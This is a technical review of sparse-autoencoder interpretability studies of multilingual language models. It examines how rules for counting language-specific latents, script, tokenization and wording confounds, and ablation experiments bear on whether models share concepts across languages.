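The rules use a latent's firing rate and mean activation in each language. The firing rate $p_k$ is the proportion of tokens in language $k$ on which the latent is active. The mean activation $\mu_k$ is its average activation over all tokens in that language, including those where its activation is zero. Therefore, $\mu_k$ equals $p_k$ times the latent's average activation on the tokens where it is active.

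### Three rules

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, rank latents by a monolinguality score, $\nu$. With $K$ languages, the score of a latent for language $L$ is its mean activation in $L$ minus its average over the others:

$$\nu^L = \mu_L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq L} \mu_k$$

The latents with the highest $\nu$ for a language count as specific to it. The rule has no cut-off, so every language gets some language-specific latents, even if their $\nu$ is low. Because $\nu$ is a difference and not a ratio, it favours latents with large activations. A latent with a mean activation of 100 in Turkish and 90 everywhere else scores 10, and outranks one with a mean of 5 in Turkish and 0 elsewhere, which scores 5.

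SAE-LAPE, the method of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, ignores strength and uses only firing rates. It adapts an earlier method for neurons called language activation probability entropy. It first rescales a latent's rates so that they add up to 1, then computes their entropy:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

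$H$ is 0 for a latent that fires in only one language and $\ln K$ for one that fires equally often in all of them. The neuron method selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. SAE-LAPE selects latents as follows:

1. Keep latents that fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language.
2. Assign each latent to every language in which its rate is at least half of its highest rate.
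3. Call the latent language-specific if it has only one language.

These steps set no cut-off for $H$, so the entropy only describes the selected latents, despite the method's name. The ratio of one half is also a choice, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses 0.8 instead. The higher ratio makes it harder for a second language to qualify, so more latents count as language-specific.

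Under a firing-share rule, a latent is language-specific if one language supplies more than a fixed share of its total firing, such as 60%. If every language contributes the same number of tokens, the shares are the $p'_k$ above. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), which removes language identity from the text embeddings used in search, instead sets one threshold for the rate itself. A unit is unique to a language if its rate reaches the threshold only in that language.

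### One latent under all three rules

Imagine a latent that fires often but weakly in Turkish, and less often but strongly in English:

| | English | Turkish | Chinese | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Average strength when active | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean activation | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| $\nu$ | 1.35 | 0.02 | −0.65 | −0.73 |
| Rate relative to the highest | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
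| Share of firing | 21% | 47% | 18% | 14% |

By $\nu$, this latent is a candidate English latent. If a researcher takes the top two latents for each language, it counts as English-specific if at most one other latent scores above 1.35. Under SAE-LAPE it is Turkish-specific, because its rate in every other language is less than half its Turkish rate. (A latent that fires on 40% of Turkish tokens should easily appear in 98% of Turkish sentences.) Under a 60% firing-share rule it is not specific to any language. Its entropy is 1.27, or 0.91 of the maximum for four languages, so it would count as shared under a rule that treats high entropy as a sign of sharing.

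SAE-LAPE can also be stricter than the firing-share rule. A latent that fires on 30% of Turkish tokens, 20% of English tokens and nothing else gets 60% of its firing from Turkish, so the firing-share rule would classify it as Turkish-specific. SAE-LAPE would assign it to both languages because the English rate is two-thirds of the Turkish one.

Real latents can behave like the invented one. In Llama 3.2 1B, SAE-LAPE classified latent 97688 of layer 10 as Turkish-specific, but it activated most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A layer 8 latent classified as Japanese-specific activated strongly on parts of Bulgarian words.

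The result also depends on which activations a researcher counts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* computes its entropy score, scaled from 0 to 1, in two ways. One uses the 100 sequences that activate a unit most strongly. For the invented latent, these would probably all be English, giving a score of 0. The other uses 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, balanced across languages, and counts a sequence if the unit fires on at least one of its tokens. If the invented latent fires independently on each token, it would fire in 96% of English sequences, over 99% of Turkish, 93% of Chinese and 87% of Greek. Its score would be above 0.99. In the study, the two methods gave similar curves across layers, so such disagreement may be uncommon.

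### What ν and SAE-LAPE found

Deng and colleagues applied $\nu$ to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the first 100 FLORES-200 sentences in each of ten languages. Their dictionaries came from the public Gemma Scope and LLaMA-Scope sets. The Llama dictionaries had eight times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, or about 33,000. For Gemma, they used the dictionary with the second-lowest L0 at each layer but did not state its width. A low L0 reduces recall, so using these Gemma dictionaries may have made language-specific latents easier to find.

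In most languages, one latent had a much higher $\nu$ than the rest, and in some a second also stood out. Deng and colleagues compared the top four with a single random latent, whose score was close to zero. This is a weak baseline, because the highest of thousands of scores would beat a random one even if language made no difference. Shuffling the language labels and recomputing $\nu$ would show how high the top score gets by chance. Their stronger evidence is that removing the top two latents' directions from the activations made the model's predictions worse mainly in the target language.

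The labels can also overlap. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the latent that ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish. This can happen because $\nu$ averages over all the other languages. A latent with a mean activation of 9 in both French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages scores 8 for each, only slightly less than the 9 it would score for French if it fired only in French.

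Deng and colleagues also tested sentences that switch language at the last word. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latent more after a Spanish beginning than it did alone, and activated the latent for its own language less. So a latent's firing rate on single-language text reflects the context as well as the words themselves.

The SAE-LAPE study used 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages, drawn from FLORES+ and two other multilingual datasets. Its main dictionaries were TopK SAEs, one for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,072 latents each and 32 active per token. They read the output of each layer's feed-forward network, one of the two components that add to the residual stream. Out of about two million latents, the method found 540 language-specific ones and 503 shared by two or more languages. The language-specific latents and those shared by two to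 eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

Together, the two categories cover only about 0.05% of the latents, mainly because of the 10% filter. With 32 of 131,072 latents active on each token, the average firing rate is about 0.02%, and at most 320 latents per layer can fire on at least 10% of the tokens in any one language. Latents for almost any topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, fire much less often. SAE-LAPE therefore counts latents for pervasive properties of a language, such as its common endings and function words. Its counts provide very little evidence about whether the model shares ordinary concepts between languages.

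The five main languages in the dictionaries' training text, led by English with 74% of it, all had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten languages. German, for example, had 13 and Russian had 26. This is surprising because, under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, common languages should get more latents. The filter may also explain this result. If a dictionary divides English among many narrow latents, each may fire on too few tokens to pass the filter. The study suggests something similar for English, and two of the English latents that did pass respond to different styles, one to conversation and the other to formal writing. A language with a low count can therefore still have many narrow latents of its own.

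### The Tiny Aya study

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (July 2026) uses a firing-share rule, which can classify nearly every latent in a dictionary because it has no minimum firing rate. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. Its four variants share a base: Global is balanced, Fire focuses on South Asia, Earth on Africa and West Asia, and Water on East and Southeast Asia. Farseen Shaikh and two teammates trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each variant at layer 28 of 36, using a balanced mix of text in 61 languages. They then ran about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in each language through each variant. The reconstructions explained about 95% of the variance, and almost no latents were dead.

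A latent counts as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing comes from one language, and as script-specific if at least 50% comes from one writing system. It counts as universal if the entropy of its firing across scripts is at least 0.70. The rest are mixed. The table gives each category as a percentage of the 16,384 latents.

| Variant | Universal | Mixed | Script-specific | Language-specific |
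|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 76.3% | 16.1% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Fire | 78.8% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Earth | 77.1% | 16.4% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| Water | 76.4% | 17.0% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

In the Global variant, this amounts to 12,504 universal latents and 226 language-specific ones. One universal latent fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts.

The study also measured density, which is L0 computed separately for each language. Irish had about 645 active latents per token and Welsh 398, compared with 218 for Yoruba, 143 for English, 103 for Hindi and 90 for Gujarati. Without Irish and Welsh, the highest density is still about 2.4 times the lowest.

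An ordinary TopK SAE could not show such a gap because it activates a fixed number of latents per token. The Tiny Aya dictionaries use the batch TopK design, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced to let this number vary. During training, it keeps the strongest $n \times k$ activations in a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. In one dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues examined, the number ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's latents don't depend on the rest of the batch.

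For Tiny Aya, the thresholds let through an average of about 140 latents per token at test time (the average L0), more than twice the $k = 64$ used in training. The study warns that some latents with low activations fire broadly at this setting and end up in the universal category, so the exact figure of 76% depends on the setting.

#### Irish and the base-rate correction

The density gap strongly affects the firing-share rule. At first, 941 latents in the Global variant counted as language-specific, and 752 of them (80%) were Irish. Irish accounted for a large share of many latents' firing because so many latents were active on each Irish token. The researchers therefore gave every language an equal firing budget before calculating the shares. This reduced the number of language-specific latents to 226, of which 93 (41%) were Irish. Irish and Welsh together still made up 52% of the total,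 and 40 of the 61 languages had at most one language-specific latent.

A simple way to equalise the budgets is to divide each latent's firing rate in a language by that language's density. Suppose a latent fires on 6% of Irish tokens, 4% of English tokens and nothing else. Irish supplies 60% of its firing, so it counts as Irish-specific. Dividing the rates by 645 for Irish and 143 for English raises the English share to 75%, so the same latent counts as English-specific. The correction makes sense if Irish inflates the firing of all latents alike, but it could hide some Irish-only directions if the model really has many of them.

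It isn't clear why Irish has such a high density. Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries activate more latents on text unlike their training data, so the density might be high because the dictionary fits Irish text poorly. Comparing the variance explained in each language would help test this, but the study gives only one figure per variant.

#### The tokenization check

Finer tokenization probably does not explain why some languages have higher density than others. In the study, languages with shorter tokens tended to have slightly fewer active latents, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.16 across the 61 languages. The languages of India had the most finely split text but were among the least dense.

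This makes it unlikely that finer splitting causes high density in general, but tokenization could also have the opposite effect. A short piece of a word may carry less information than a whole word and so need fewer latents, which would give finely split languages a low density. This seems to matter for Gujarati, which has fewer active latents per token than English but about 74 per character, compared with about 30 for European languages. Irish is high by both measures, with about 223 per character. It has about seven times as many as Gujarati per token and three times as many per character.

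Irish is therefore an outlier whichever unit is used, but Gujarati's low position depends on the unit. Since FLORES-200 is a parallel corpus, the number of active latents per sentence would be a useful third measure.

#### Which conclusions hold up

The best-supported conclusion is that broadly firing latents greatly outnumber language-specific ones in these dictionaries. Even without the correction, only 5.7% of latents in the Global dictionary were language-specific. The study used one random seed, but the four variants serve as an informal replication, since their dictionaries were trained separately and 76% to 79% of the latents in each were universal.

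The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers did not test other thresholds. If half of a latent's firing is in Irish and the rest is spread evenly over 60 other languages, it fires 60 times as often in Irish as in any other language but misses the 60% threshold. It would count as Irish-specific under SAE-LAPE's ratio rule. The universal category can also include latents that do not fire in every script. With ten scripts and an entropy scaled from 0 to 1, a latent that fires equally in six scripts and never in the other four would score 0.78 and count as universal.

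All the dictionaries had the same width, which is the biggest limitation for claims about the model. If a dictionary of 16,384 latents shared none of them between 61 languages, each language would have only about 269. By the frequency rule, a pattern found in only one of 61 equally common languages would need to appear about once every 269 tokens of that language to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Common endings and function words appear that often, but a Turkish version of "baseball" would not.

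The language-specific latents whose labels the researchers checked by hand fit this pattern. They respond to the Javanese relative pronoun *sing*, to German pronouns and particles such as *sie* and *zu*, and to Nepali verb endings. A much wider dictionary might split many of the universal latents by language.

The comparison between variants is less conclusive. Their similar counts could mean that regional training redistributes existing features instead of creating new ones, or that four dictionaries of the same design divide up their latents in similar ways. Cohere Labs acknowledges this and plans to train one shared dictionary across models. The finding that the Earth variant has no extra latents for its own region is also weak evidence about the model, because the dictionaries' training text did not include Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu.

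The density gap is a valid measurement of the Global dictionary, but it doesn't show that Irish is harder for the model to process or that the model performs worse in Gujarati. In a small test on Thai, the activity of the Thai latents had almost no correlation with answer quality across 30 generated answers (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41). The latents fired just as strongly when the model made up facts in fluent Thai. With so few answers, the test can rule out only a strong relationship.

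### Broad firing and shared directions

A latent can fire in every language without representing a shared concept. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for latents in Llama 3.1 8B that fired in each of 100 sentences in a language. They repeated the search on sequences of random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The two sets overlapped almost completely, and typically fewer than five latents per language fired in every sentence but not in every random sequence. Many of the overlapping latents seemed to respond to punctuation, whitespace or other symbols.

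The random sequences still contain words and pieces of words, so this filter might remove some latents that track meaning. It also covers only latents that fire in every sentence. Even so, running random tokens through the Tiny Aya dictionaries would take little compute and would show how many of the 12,504 universal latents in the Global variant fire only on meaningful text.

Firing rates can also mislead because they count weak and strong activations equally. Suppose a latent fires with strength 0.1 on 20% of the tokens in every language, and with strength 10 on another 2% of Turkish tokens, all of them plural nouns. Its firing rate is 22% in Turkish and 20% elsewhere, so it looks universal. But its mean activation is 11 times as high in Turkish as in any other language, and if a researcher ignored activations of 0.1 or less, it would fire only on Turkish tokens.

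A count can also miss sharing because $\nu$, SAE-LAPE and firing shares don't use decoder directions. If a dictionary had a separate latent for plurals in each of 61 languages, a firing-share rule would count 61 language-specific latents and no shared one, even if each latent's decoder direction lay mostly along the same plural direction.

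## Telling language apart from script and wording

Counting rules such as $\nu$ and SAE-LAPE compare a latent's activity on text in different languages. Those texts also differ in alphabet, phrasing, and how the tokenizer splits their words. A latent that responds to any of these differences can look specific to a language.

The simplest confusion is between a language and its script. If Greek is the only language in a test set that uses the Greek alphabet, a latent for Greek letters will fire only on Greek text, just as a latent for the language would. A shared script can also make languages look closer than they are. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that some neurons tied to Chinese in the model SeaLLMs3 7B were also tied to Japanese, an unrelated language that uses many of the same characters.

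Tokenization matters because researchers usually count firing per token. With Gemma-3-27B's tokenizer, the sentences in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* take 1.24 tokens per word in English and 2.26 in Serbian written in Cyrillic. A latent that fires once per word, on the last token, would fire on 81% of English tokens but 44% of Serbian ones. The Serbian rate is 0.55 times the English one, so SAE-LAPE would assign the latent to both languages with a ratio of 0.5, but to English alone with 0.8. The tokenization check on Tiny Aya doesn't rule out this effect, because it concerned the total number of active latents, which can stay the same while the rates of individual latents change.

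Even in a parallel corpus, phrasing can differ between languages. Suppose an English sentence has "the committee approved the budget", and the Turkish translation has the equivalent of "the budget received the committee's approval". A latent for verbs of approval might fire only on the English. It might also fail to fire on an English paraphrase worded like the Turkish, in which case the difference is due to wording rather than language.

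### Measuring overlap

To separate these influences, researchers change one aspect of a text at a time and compare the latents that fire before and after. They usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, the Serbian word for "books" is *knjige* in Latin letters and *књиге* in Cyrillic. Suppose five latents fire on each form, four of them shared (for books, plurals, nouns and Serbian) and one specific to the alphabet. The sets share four latents out of six in total, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67, although 80% of the latents that fire on one form also fire on the other. Two sets of equal size with an index of $J$ share a proportion $2J/(1+J)$ of their latents, so moderate values represent more sharing than they seem to.

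### Romanised text

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* rewrites text in Latin letters (romanisation) and checks whether the same units still count as language-associated. It examines single neurons and SAE latents in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs are public ones for the models' feed-forward layers, TopK for Llama and JumpReLU for Gemma. The romanisation test uses FLORES+ sentences in 11 languages, nine of which have a non-Latin script.

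The researchers ran SAE-LAPE separately on native and romanised text and compared the sets of latents it selected for each language. The Jaccard index was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. The average overlap between native and romanised text was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, but the paper doesn't separate neurons from latents in these averages.

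Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. The sets of features selected from the original and shuffled text had an overlap of about 0.60, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai. The comparison is useful because SAE-LAPE's thresholds would make the selected sets differ somewhat after any change to the text. The shuffling test used two additional datasets, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

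Low overlap could also mean that the models don't understand romanised text. To check this, the researchers had the models translate romanised text into English and scored the results with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. In Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, but from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. The paper concludes that poor understanding isn't the cause of the low overlap, which is reasonable for Russian but not for Japanese.

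The paper also uses perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, to test how much the model relies on different groups of neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers replaced neurons' activity on Hindi with their average activity on English, and vice versa. For neurons selected only on native-script text, this multiplied perplexity by 1.50 on English and 0.31 on Hindi, where the model often switched to writing English. For neurons selected on both native-script and romanised text, the factors were 0.95 and 1.05. In a separate test, zeroing the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied perplexity by 1.12 on English and 2.79 on Hindi.

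The paper concludes that neurons unaffected by surface changes matter most for generating text. The shuffling result fits this conclusion, but the romanisation result is evidence against it, because the neurons tied to one script had the larger effects. None of these interventions involved SAE latents.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Transliteration software often produces spellings that people seldom use, so romanising a text changes how familiar it is as well as its script. Serbian avoids most of this problem because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, with a fixed conversion between them. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 Serbian sentences in both alphabets, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents for five sizes of Gemma 3. It measured the overlap between all the latents active on the last token of each sentence, averaged over several layers.

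| Model size | Same sentence, two alphabets | Paraphrase, same alphabet | Unrelated sentence, other alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the script alters the latents less than rewording the sentence does. That is true on average and in the three larger models, but not in the two smallest. The unrelated sentences provide a baseline for the first column. In the smallest model, a sentence's overlap with its version in the other alphabet was only 0.08 higher than its overlap with an unrelated sentence. In the largest model, it was 0.44 higher.

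Karne's larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found an average overlap of 0.39 in Gemma-3-27B between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. These figures reflect changes in script, language and wording together. The study also changed one property at a time. The last column below converts each overlap index into the approximate share of latents in common, assuming sets of equal size.

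| Sentences compared | Jaccard index | Latents in common |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | 0.73 | 84% |
| English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

The third row, which compares Serbian with Russian, is the closest to a pure change of language, and a third of the latents differ. Much of that difference might come from wording, because translation also changes the words, and rewording a sentence within English replaces 23% of the latents. Russian and Serbian are also closely related, and a more distant pair might overlap less.

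The study checked whether tokenization explained the overlap between alphabets. The Cyrillic version of a sentence had 5.4 more tokens than the Latin version on average, but the size of this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. This result rules out a strong effect of token count, but it doesn't test the effect of having different tokens, because almost every word has different tokens in the two alphabets.

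### Why the two results differ

The romanisation study reports nearly disjoint sets of latents, and the Serbian study reports substantial overlap. The main reason is probably that they compare different latents. The Serbian study includes every latent active on the last token. The romanisation study includes only language-associated latents, which must have low entropy and a dominant language, so it excludes any that fire about equally in all languages.

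Suppose that 20 latents fire on a Serbian sentence in each alphabet, and that 17 of them are the same. Of these 17, 16 fire in many languages and one fires mainly in Serbian. The other three in each set respond to features of Serbian text in that alphabet. Comparing all active latents gives an index of 17/23, or 0.74. Comparing only the language-associated latents leaves four in each set, with one in common, and gives 1/7, or 0.14. The same dictionary and sentence can therefore produce either result, depending only on which latents the researcher selects.

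The near-zero overlap between romanised text and English excludes latents that also fire in the other languages. Romanised Hindi and English could therefore share most of their active latents and still show almost no overlap.

Romanising all the languages at once further complicates the rerun. A latent might fire just as often on romanised Hindi as on Hindi in its native script, but drop out of the Hindi set because it now also fires on romanised Bengali, Marathi and Urdu.

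Selection probably doesn't explain everything. The Serbian study's overlap between alphabets fell from 0.73 to 0.48 when the test was repeated on Llama-3.1-8B, much closer to the 0.25 for romanised text in Llama-3-8B. The romanised text was less familiar, and the two studies used dictionaries for different parts of the model. The studies' choice of tokens could matter too. Most sentences presumably end in a full stop, which is the same token in both Serbian alphabets, so the last token may activate fewer latents for letters than the words before it. But the unrelated sentences share that full stop and overlap far less, so the full stop alone can't explain the result.

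Applying each study's measure to the other's text would show how much of the difference comes from selection, but neither study did this. For now, the results are compatible, because a dictionary can have separate latents for particular scripts while most of the latents active on a sentence fire in either script. The romanisation paper's stronger claim, that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces, doesn't follow from a measure that leaves out the shared latents.

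The script-specific latents are not necessarily artefacts of the dictionary, though. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, without an SAE, to distinguish native from romanised Hindi and Arabic. The probes were nearly perfect in the later layers, where the model's representations of the two forms of a sentence also became less similar. The overlap between Serbian alphabets likewise dropped sharply near the output of Gemma-3-27B. This makes sense because a model has to choose letters when it is about to write a word.

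### Labels that hold only in some languages

Dictionaries have too many latents for people to inspect individually, so researchers often rely on automatic labels. A language model reads the examples on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. If those examples are mostly English, the label may describe a concept correctly but not show that the latent often fails to fire on it in other languages.

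*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. It selects latents that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and keeps those whose label describes content rather than spelling or grammar. It then counts how often they fail to fire on other versions of the same sentence. For example, one latent labelled "musical instruments" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about how to move a bow, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

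| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the same latents failed to fire 77% to 96% of the time, so they respond to content. The gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated, because the study selected latents that fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The difference between the Serbian alphabets is more reliable, since neither alphabet was used in the selection. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. This fits the study's estimate that Cyrillic is the rarer form of Serbian online.

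A latent can miss a sentence for reasons other than failing to recognise its labelled concept. In a hand check of 60 misses, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label didn't cover. A narrower latent might also have fired instead, as in absorption, so a miss is not evidence that the model has lost the concept. The dictionaries' low L0, only 10 to 20, may also lower recall.

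Even within English, a latent may not fire on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored high for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. In a sample of the texts that failed to activate their latent, human judges rated 79% as indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for real examples themselves. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activate a latent, was also lower in wider dictionaries. A wider dictionary could therefore have more latents that miss Turkish examples without any of them splitting by language.

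Labels written from multilingual text may still miss some of the languages a latent fires in. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* drew on text in 15 languages to label its 540 language-specific latents, but based each label on the latent's 40 strongest examples. If a latent fires more strongly in English than in Turkish, all 40 could be English. Taking some examples from each language would make such differences visible.

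### What to control for

To claim that a dictionary splits a concept by language, a researcher has to show that the split remains when script, tokenization and wording are the same, or measure how much each contributes. Script is the easiest to control when two languages can share one, as Serbian and Russian can with Cyrillic. A latent that fires on Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script but not on Russian is a better candidate for a Serbian latent than one that fires only on Cyrillic Serbian.

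Counting how often a latent fires per word or per sentence, as well as per token, helps separate the effect of language from that of tokenization. So does repeating the test on words with the same number of tokens in each language. Separating language from wording requires paraphrases within each language. If a plural latent misses 20% of English plurals after a paraphrase and 25% of Turkish plurals after a translation, only the additional 5 percentage points could be due to language. Any measure of overlap also needs unrelated sentences as a baseline.

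Some languages make these controls difficult. A latent that fires on plurals in English but not in Chinese could be responding to the script. Romanising the Chinese would not reliably test this, because Llama-3-8B's translation score for Chinese falls from 0.69 to 0.29 when the text is romanised. If the latent did not fire on the romanised version either, the reason might be that the model processes romanised Chinese poorly.

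## What interventions on multilingual features show

Brinkmann and colleagues make the fullest case that a model shares concepts across languages, because they intervened on latents as well as recording when they fire. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes ablating a latent as subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream and changing nothing else, so any later change must come from what that latent contributed. Steering instead adds a decoder direction or raises a latent's activation above its normal level. Both interventions can show what a latent does, rather than only when it is active.

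### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was built to support 23 languages. Their sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection that labels the grammar of every word. For each grammatical concept labeled in at least six languages, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a separate linear probe in each language. Each probe's input was the residual stream after layer 16, the middle of the model, summed over all the tokens in a sentence. Each model's dictionary took its input from the same layer and had about 33,000 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in the activation.

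To find the latents behind each probe's answer, they used attribution patching. The exact method, activation patching, replaces a latent's activation on one input with its value on a contrasting input, such as "dogs" for "dog", and records how much the probe's score $m$ changes. This takes a separate run for every latent, so attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from the gradient:

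$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\left(f_i^{\text{contrast}} - f_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

In this study the estimate should be almost exact, because the probe is linear and is applied to the same layer as the dictionary. The gradient is therefore the dot product of the probe's direction and the latent's decoder direction. But no part of the model lies between the latent and the probe, so the scores identify the latents that carry information about a concept at layer 16 and don't show how later layers use that information.

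For each concept and language, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 latents with the largest effects and measured the overlap between languages with the Jaccard index. The overlap reached 50%, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 latents. Latent 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was greater for concepts found in more languages, such as number. It was similar in the two models except for a few concepts, such as negative polarity.

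As a baseline, the multilingual latents for one concept overlapped with those for another by 13.9% on average, and by 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number. Many languages mark these two together, as French does in *il* ("he"). The 50% overlap within a concept is a maximum, while the 13.9% is an average, so comparing them exaggerates how specific the shared latents are to each concept.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated latents and measured the probes' accuracy again. They counted a latent as multilingual if it was among the top 32 in at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual latents reduced the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%, and ablating only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64%. They concluded that the probes rely mainly on a small set of latents shared by many languages.

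### Editing translations

In the translation experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model's own output by asking it to translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed one latent for tense, gender or number. They left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't mark it. The test sentences came in pairs that differed in one grammatical property. In Turkish, for example, a sentence about one nurse ends in *değil* ("is not") and its plural counterpart in *değiller* ("are not").

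The researchers chose one multilingual latent per concept by inspecting when it fired, then set it to a multiple of its highest recorded activation. They made this change at the last token of each generation step and left the reconstruction error in place. To score an edit, they ran the finished translation through the unmodified model and checked whether the output of the probe for that concept had changed. Each setting had 64 examples.

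Editing one latent was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, and the edits rarely changed other concepts. But for some concepts, a single latent often had too little effect. On ordinary sentences from FLORES-101, some edits failed and others produced nonsense. The edits also needed different strengths for different concepts and languages. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote, so the list of 32 is an imperfect guide to which latents matter for output.

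### How much depends on the dictionary

The ablation result is weaker than it appears because the ablated sets differ in size. Suppose 24 of the 32 latents in the Turkish list for plural also appear in another language's list. Ablating the multilingual latents then removes 24 of the most influential latents for Turkish, while ablating the monolingual ones removes only eight. The comparison within the multilingual set has a similar problem because Brinkmann and colleagues ranked latents by the average strength of their effects as well as by the number of languages. Ablating the top quarter would therefore do more damage even if the number of languages made no difference.

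Liu and Deng use a fairer control in their own ablations, though not for languages. They pair each latent with another from the same layer that fires on the same token and makes a contribution of the same length. Matching multilingual latents with monolingual ones in a similar way would separate the effect of being shared across languages from the effect of the size of their contribution.

The definition of "multilingual" is also broad enough to include a latent that matters only in Spanish and Portuguese. The number of languages per latent roughly followed a power law, with many latents mattering in a few languages and a few in nearly all. This is less of a problem for the result on the top quarter, because those latents matter in the most languages.

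The dictionaries' training data and size made shared latents more likely. The researchers trained them at a single size on 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English. If Turkish made up 0.01% of that text and one Turkish token in ten belonged to a plural noun, Turkish plurals would occur once per 100,000 tokens. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 33,000 live latents is likely to have a separate latent only for patterns that occur at least about once per 33,000 tokens. It would therefore probably lack a Turkish plural latent even if the model had a separate Turkish plural direction. A wider dictionary, or one trained on an even mix of languages, might split some of the shared latents and reduce the 50% overlap.

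The shortage of Turkish text also supports the case that languages share a plural direction. A dictionary can merge two directions into one latent only if both are common enough in its training text to influence that latent. This dictionary was trained on so little Turkish that it must have learned its plural direction almost entirely from English and other common languages. If that direction also separates Turkish plurals from singulars, the similarity is probably in the model's activations rather than a result of merging.

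Similar overlap in Llama and Aya is weaker evidence about the models' training. Brinkmann and colleagues take it to mean that English-heavy and balanced training produce equally general grammatical concepts. But both dictionaries had the same design and used the same English-heavy text, which could have made the two models look more alike than they are.

The Llama dictionary also reconstructed Chinese less well than English, with scores of 0.81 and 0.93 respectively. The part it failed to reconstruct could include a plural direction specific to Chinese, which then could not appear in any list of latents.

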